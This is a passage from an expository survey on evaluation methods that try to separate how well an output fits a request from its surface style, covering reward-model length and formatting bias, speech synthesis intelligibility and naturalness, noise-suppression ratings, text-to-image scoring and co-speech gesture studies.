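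Srivastava and colleagues tested their reward model by using it to select answers instead of for training. A fixed language model wrote N answers to each prompt, their reward model and an ordinary one each selected its highest-scoring answer, and GPT-4 judged which of the two was better.

| Answers to choose from | Their pick wins | Ordinary pick wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% |
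| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% |

The lead grows with the number of answers only because ties become rarer. Excluding ties, their reward model wins 67% of the time in both rows. That is a solid advantage, at least according to GPT-4, whose judgments also favor certain styles. But the model writing the answers never changes, so it can't learn to produce what the reward model scores highly.

*RRM* provides more relevant evidence. It reports that its augmented data improved both the reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language models trained with that reward model, but quality can improve without fit improving. A more direct experiment would train the same language model twice, once with an ordinary reward model and once with a corrected one, and compare the matched preference rates of the two versions. The rate would be higher with the corrected reward model if the correction had improved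 fit, but not if it had only made the answers shorter.

### When the user asked for the style

All these remedies treat style as irrelevant, which is wrong when the prompt asks for a particular style. A reward model trained on enough ties between paragraphs and lists could learn to ignore formatting even when the prompt asks for numbered steps.

RM-Bench can't detect this failure, because its right answers count as right in all three styles. A reward model that ignored every request for brevity could still get a perfect score. RewardBench 2 includes a section on following precise instructions, but an average over all its sections doesn't show whether a model ignores requests about style.

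The closest evidence comes from a side effect of patterning. On harmless prompts that sound alarming, the reweighted model's easy score fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a refusal less than half as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall, even though the full answers were rightly preferred because they did what the user asked. When the researchers set those weights back to 1, the fall in the easy score shrank from 44 points to 13, and the overall gain on the hard cells remained.

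A more detailed target, with separate goals for each kind of prompt, was meant to reduce reliance on length only where length is irrelevant, rather than everywhere. It almost eliminated the collapse, but the overall gain on the hard cells dropped to 10.2 points and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3.

For requests about style, the fix is to cross the answers with the prompts, so that the same two answers can have different labels depending on what the user wanted.

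| Prompt | Label for a paragraph and a list with the same advice |
|---|---|
| "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" | Tie |
| "... Give me numbered steps." | The list wins |
| "... Write it as one paragraph I can text to my sister." | The paragraph wins |

A reward model has to use the prompt to learn all three labels. It can't learn them by always scoring lists higher, always scoring them lower or ignoring them. The same three comparisons also make a good test if the researcher keeps some prompts out of training.

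The label in the first row is still open to argument. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study strongly preferred lists that nobody had asked for, and they may have been right that lists are easier to follow. A developer who accepts that preference can replace the two halves in the tie formula with the measured shares. If 60% of raters choose the list, the formula becomes

−[0.6 log σ(m) + 0.4 log σ(−m)]

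where m is now the list's score minus the paragraph's. Its minimum is at m = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the list earns a small bonus in place of a large one. The measured share will depend on whether researchers asked the raters which answer they prefer or which one suits the request.

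## Images, speech and animated characters

Researchers usually have to rewrite a text to separate its appropriateness from its surface quality. With speech, images and animation, they can often remove or replace one part of what raters see or hear and leave the rest unchanged.

### Transcribing the words and rating the voice

When a speech synthesiser reads a text aloud, the most basic part of fit is that listeners can make out the words. Researchers test this without asking for opinions, because they know what the text says. They have people write down what they hear, then divide the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words in the text. If a listener writes "the ship sails at nine" for "the ship sails at five", the error rate is one in five, or 20%.

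There is no right answer for how natural synthetic speech sounds, so listeners rate its naturalness, usually from 1 to 5. King (2026) points out in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that researchers seldom tell listeners what "naturalness" means, and that listeners probably confuse it with other things, such as audio quality.

Results from the Blizzard Challenge, an annual contest for speech synthesisers, show why it helps to measure both naturalness and intelligibility. In 2006 and 2008, the most natural-sounding systems spliced together fragments of recorded speech, while the most intelligible ones generated speech from a statistical model. King reports that this pattern lasted for nearly ten years. In a 2010 test with added background noise, one system was easier to understand than a human recording because it imitated how people change their voices in noisy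 places.

When transcribing speech, listeners can guess a word they didn't catch from the rest of the sentence. To prevent this, researchers can use semantically unpredictable sentences, such as "The polite chair drank the loud window". *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) mentions this kind of test material. Transcription also stops distinguishing between systems once they all do well, and by 2020 four Blizzard entries were as intelligible as recorded speech. Many researchers now use speech recognition software instead of listeners, but it handles accents and mispronunciations so well that it probably overestimates how much people would understand.

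### A foreign accent as the thing to ignore

Ratings of naturalness can include a judgement of appropriateness. *What is Naturalness?* (Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte, 2025) describes naturalness as having many facets, including how human a voice sounds and how appropriate it is for its use. These two can differ when a voice has a foreign accent, since a synthesiser may be meant to have one.

Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, crossed accent with sound processing. They recorded 20 Japanese learners and four Americans reading five English sentences, and made four versions of each recording. All four versions were cleaned of noise, and three also went through programs that take speech apart and rebuild it, with varying amounts of damage. Each of 320 listeners rated 48 of the 480 clips from 1 to 5 under one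 of four instructions.

The table shows how far average ratings fell for a Japanese accent and for the most damaging program. Dividing the accent drop by the program drop gives a contamination ratio.

| Question | Listeners' language | Drop for accent | Drop for processing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How natural? | English | 1.41 | 0.45 | 3.1 |
| How natural? | Japanese | 0.82 | 0.57 | 1.4 |
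| How human-like? | English | 1.12 | 0.62 | 1.8 |
| How human-like? | Japanese | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| How natural as non-native speech? | English | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| How natural as non-native speech? | Japanese | 0.29 | 0.19 | 1.5 |

Among English-speaking listeners, accent affected ratings of human-likeness more than the worst processing did, even though every speaker was human. Asking about human-likeness did reduce the effect of accent in both groups, and listeners who knew the accent well were less affected by it.

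The last row shows why the ratio is worth calculating. Japanese listeners barely marked down the accent when they judged the clips as non-native speech, but they barely marked down the damaged sound either. (The fourth instruction asked how natural the clips sounded as *native* speech, which makes accent a fair thing to count.)

Some of the drop for accent may instead reflect how much listeners liked the speakers. Cooper and colleagues warn that liking affects ratings of naturalness, and four Americans are too few to average out such preferences.

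### The same words from another conversation

A synthesiser can say the right words in a human voice and still reply badly, for example by saying "Really?" in a bored tone to someone with exciting news. Wallbridge, Bell and Lai (2021), in *It's not what you said, it's how you said it*, tested how well people notice such mismatches in real speech. They took 50 replies of one to five words from recorded phone calls and matched each with three recordings of the same words from other conversations. 67 listeners rated how likely each of the four recordings was to be the true reply.

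Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Listeners averaged about 35% when they could only read what the other person had just said, and 42% when they could hear it. The words were identical, so the listeners must have used the delivery, including timing, since the researchers kept the pause before each reply. The alternatives also came from other speakers, so listeners may have partly judged which voices or recordings seemed to belong together. A score of 42% may be close to the best possible, because many ways of saying "yeah" suit many conversations.

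Studies of synthetic speech more often rely on listeners' opinions. In *TontaubeV1* (2026), 40 listeners compared a new synthesiser with a rival and chose the recording whose pauses, emphasis and rhythm better fit the text. They preferred the new system in 281 of 400 pairs. The developers told them to disregard the voice and the recording quality, but a similar instruction failed in the first GENEA gesture challenge, and some evidence suggests it would fail for speech too. In *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2019), raters judged how appropriate a sentence was as a continuation of what they had just heard. Synthetic sentences scored lowest after a recording of human speech, apparently because they sounded worse than the speech before them.

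*CONCSS* (2023) describes a better test for a system that adapts to the conversation. The developers gave their synthesiser either the true conversation or an unrelated one as context, and people rated how well the speech suited the dialogue. This is the same idea as replacing a character's conversation partner.

Whether people want to talk to a voice also depends on more than how human it sounds. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) found that listeners judged faster speech with fewer pauses to be more human and also preferred to talk to agents who spoke that way. They preferred agents with more varied pitch too, but did not judge them to be more human. The researchers did not vary these features themselves, so something else about the voices may explain the difference.

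### Three scores for a noisy phone call

Software that removes background noise from phone calls often damages the speaker's voice. If listeners give only one score, each has to decide how much the noise and the damage should count. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, addressed this in *Subjective test methodology for evaluating speech communication systems* (2003), better known as P.835. Under this standard, listeners give separate scores for the speech, the background noise and the overall quality. The revised version, ITU's *P.835* (2026), keeps all three scores.

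Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing*, adapted the test for online raters. Listeners play each clip three times, attending to the speech, the noise or the overall quality each time. They rate the speech from "very distorted" to "not distorted", the noise from "very intrusive" to "not noticeable", and the overall quality from "bad" to "excellent". The speech and noise ratings come in random order, and the overall rating is always last. The repeated listening makes the test about twice as expensive as one with a single scale.

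The test also includes 12 reference conditions whose faults are known: one clean, four with only noise, four with only distorted speech, and three with both. These are a subset of a full crossed design of 25 conditions. They let researchers check that adding noise to undamaged speech lowers the noise score without changing the speech score.

The scores below come from a 2021 contest for noise-removal software.

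| Entry | Noise | Speech | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed calls | 2.61 | 3.89 | 2.77 |
| Team 36 | 4.66 | 3.90 | 3.78 |
| Team 38 | 2.59 | 3.92 | 2.78 |
| Team 28 | 3.60 | 2.86 | 2.64 |

Teams 38 and 28 have similar overall scores for different reasons. Team 38's software changed almost nothing, while Team 28's removed a lot of noise but damaged the voice about as much as it reduced the noise.

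In a later contest, *ICASSP 2023 Speech Signal Improvement Challenge* (2023), the speech and overall scores correlated at 0.98 across systems. This doesn't mean listeners confused the two, because in 82% of the clips the speech was worse than the background noise and so was bound to dominate the overall impression.

Noise and distortion are both surface qualities, so P.835 doesn't measure appropriateness, but its procedure would work for text. Raters could read an answer once to rate its appropriateness, once to rate the writing and once to give an overall score, and the researcher could include reference answers with only one kind of flaw.

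### Pictures that match the prompt and pictures that look good

For a generated picture, fit is how well it matches the prompt, and surface quality is how good it looks. Much of the preference data combines the two. In *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026), people ranked three images on prompt alignment, aesthetic quality and composition together. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a study of image reward models, describes one dataset whose annotators scored alignment and fidelity separately before ranking the images, and another whose annotators prioritized image quality over alignment.

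Other studies ask raters two questions. In *EPIC* (2026), raters compared 800 pairs of images. They first chose the image with better visual quality "without considering prompt alignment", and then the one that better satisfied the prompt, which appeared beneath the second question. It would be safer to have separate raters judge quality without ever seeing the prompts. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) uses different prompts for the two judgements, because a prompt with many detailed requirements can interfere with ratings of quality. As a result, it can't compare the two scores for the same picture.

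*Q-Eval-100K* (2025) treats visual quality and alignment with the prompt as separate tasks for both images and videos. Yet its instructions for an AI judge of visual quality include the prompt, which the judge shouldn't need. Video prompts may also specify movement. If a prompt asks for a dog that runs and then sits, the smoothness of the run is part of surface quality, while the order of the actions is part of the video's fit with the prompt.

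How closely the two scores agree depends partly on what people ask for. If they always ask for a sharp, pretty picture, a blurred one scores low on both. *Position* (2025), which argues that training for conventional beauty narrows artistic expression, used prompts for a wider range of looks. On 300 samples, reward models chose between a conventionally attractive image and one that fit the prompt better. Most did worse than the general image-and-text models they were built on, and one did worse than chance. The general models usually chose correctly, so the prompts weren't too hard to understand.

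This test covers only cases where beauty and fit conflict. A crossed version would show both images under a second prompt that asks for the conventional look. Prompt swaps with human raters seem rare for images, although they should be easier than for text. A picture seldom contains the words of the request, so raters usually can't identify the right prompt by matching vocabulary.

### The same gestures on different bodies

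Animation lets researchers change how a character looks without changing how it moves. *Reality Check* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this in three experiments, using recorded human gestures and synthetic ones for three 20-second speeches.

In the first, 131 people saw the same body with a still, moving, blurred or masked face and rated how well the gestures matched the speech. They gave higher ratings when the face blinked and moved its lips than when it was still. The gestures were identical, so the lip movements probably raised the ratings. The mask was more distracting than the blur, and the researchers blurred the faces from then on.

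In the second experiment, 180 people each saw one of seven avatars, from a stick figure to a lifelike reconstruction of a real person. Each avatar performed the speaker's own gestures, real gestures from another moment, and synthetic ones. The table shows how much higher people rated the speaker's own gestures, in standard deviations.

| Rating | Compared with | Lifelike avatar | Stick figure |
|---|---|---|---|
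| Human-likeness | Synthetic gestures | 2.65 | 0.88 |
| Match with speech | Real gestures from another moment | 2.33 | 1.31 |
| Match with speech | Synthetic gestures | 2.45 | 1.17 |

Using a stick figure to remove the influence of looks also hides much of the difference that researchers want to measure. A third experiment, with another 164 people, confirmed this for motion quality. They compared real and synthetic gestures side by side with the sound off, and favoured the real ones more strongly on the lifelike avatar than on the stick figure. All these results come from three speeches and one lifelike avatar, so other material could give different numbers.

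Across the seven avatars, synthetic gestures were rated as matching the speech no better than real gestures from another moment. The synthetic motion was less natural, which may have lowered its ratings. The later GENEA challenges avoided this problem by comparing each system with itself.

The second experiment also suggests that how well gestures fit the speech can affect ratings of their surface quality. Raters heard the speech but were told to ignore it when judging human-likeness, yet they rated real gestures as less human-like when the gestures came from another moment. Du and colleagues conclude that raters marked the movement down because it didn't match the speech. I think that is likely but not certain. The mismatched gestures were different recordings and may have looked a little worse even without sound. The silent experiment didn't include them, so it can't rule this out.

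### Separate raters for sight and sound

In *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation*, Milkin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ruled out this kind of leak by using two groups of raters. One group of 49 people watched silent clips and rated human-likeness, variety of motion and freedom from animation errors. Another 52 heard the speech and rated how well the gestures matched its timing and content. The clips showed gestures from four systems and the original human motion for 15 ten-second stretches of speech. All ratings used seven-point scales.

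Across the 60 synthetic clips, ratings of human-likeness correlated with ratings of timing (0.65) and content (0.62). As in the first GENEA challenge, good-looking motion may have raised the ratings for fit, or some systems may have been better at both. Adding the human recordings, which scored highest on everything, raised the correlations to 0.81 and 0.80.

Ratings of timing and content correlated at 0.97, even though the researchers had chosen speech with many gestures that depict or point to something. The same people gave both ratings, so one impression may have determined both. Alternatively, the systems that timed gestures well may also have produced gestures with the right meaning.

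A crossed design could distinguish these explanations by varying a gesture's timing and meaning independently. One change would delay a suitable gesture by a second, and the other would replace it with an unrelated gesture at the original moment. If both changes lowered the timing and meaning ratings equally, raters would not be distinguishing timing from meaning.

### Text has no mute button

Raters watching silent video can judge movement without being influenced by the words, because the words are in the audio. With text, even readers who don't see the prompt have to understand an answer's claims to judge how well it reads, and a claim they think is wrong may make the writing seem worse.

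Formatting is an exception, because researchers can replace every word with a nonsense word of the same length and have raters judge the headings, lists and overall length without knowing what the answer is about. Fluency can't be tested this way because it disappears along with the real words.

Another approach, suggested by transcription, would be to have readers study the carpet advice, put it away and write down the steps. Counting the steps they got right would measure how clearly the answer is written without asking for their opinion of it.
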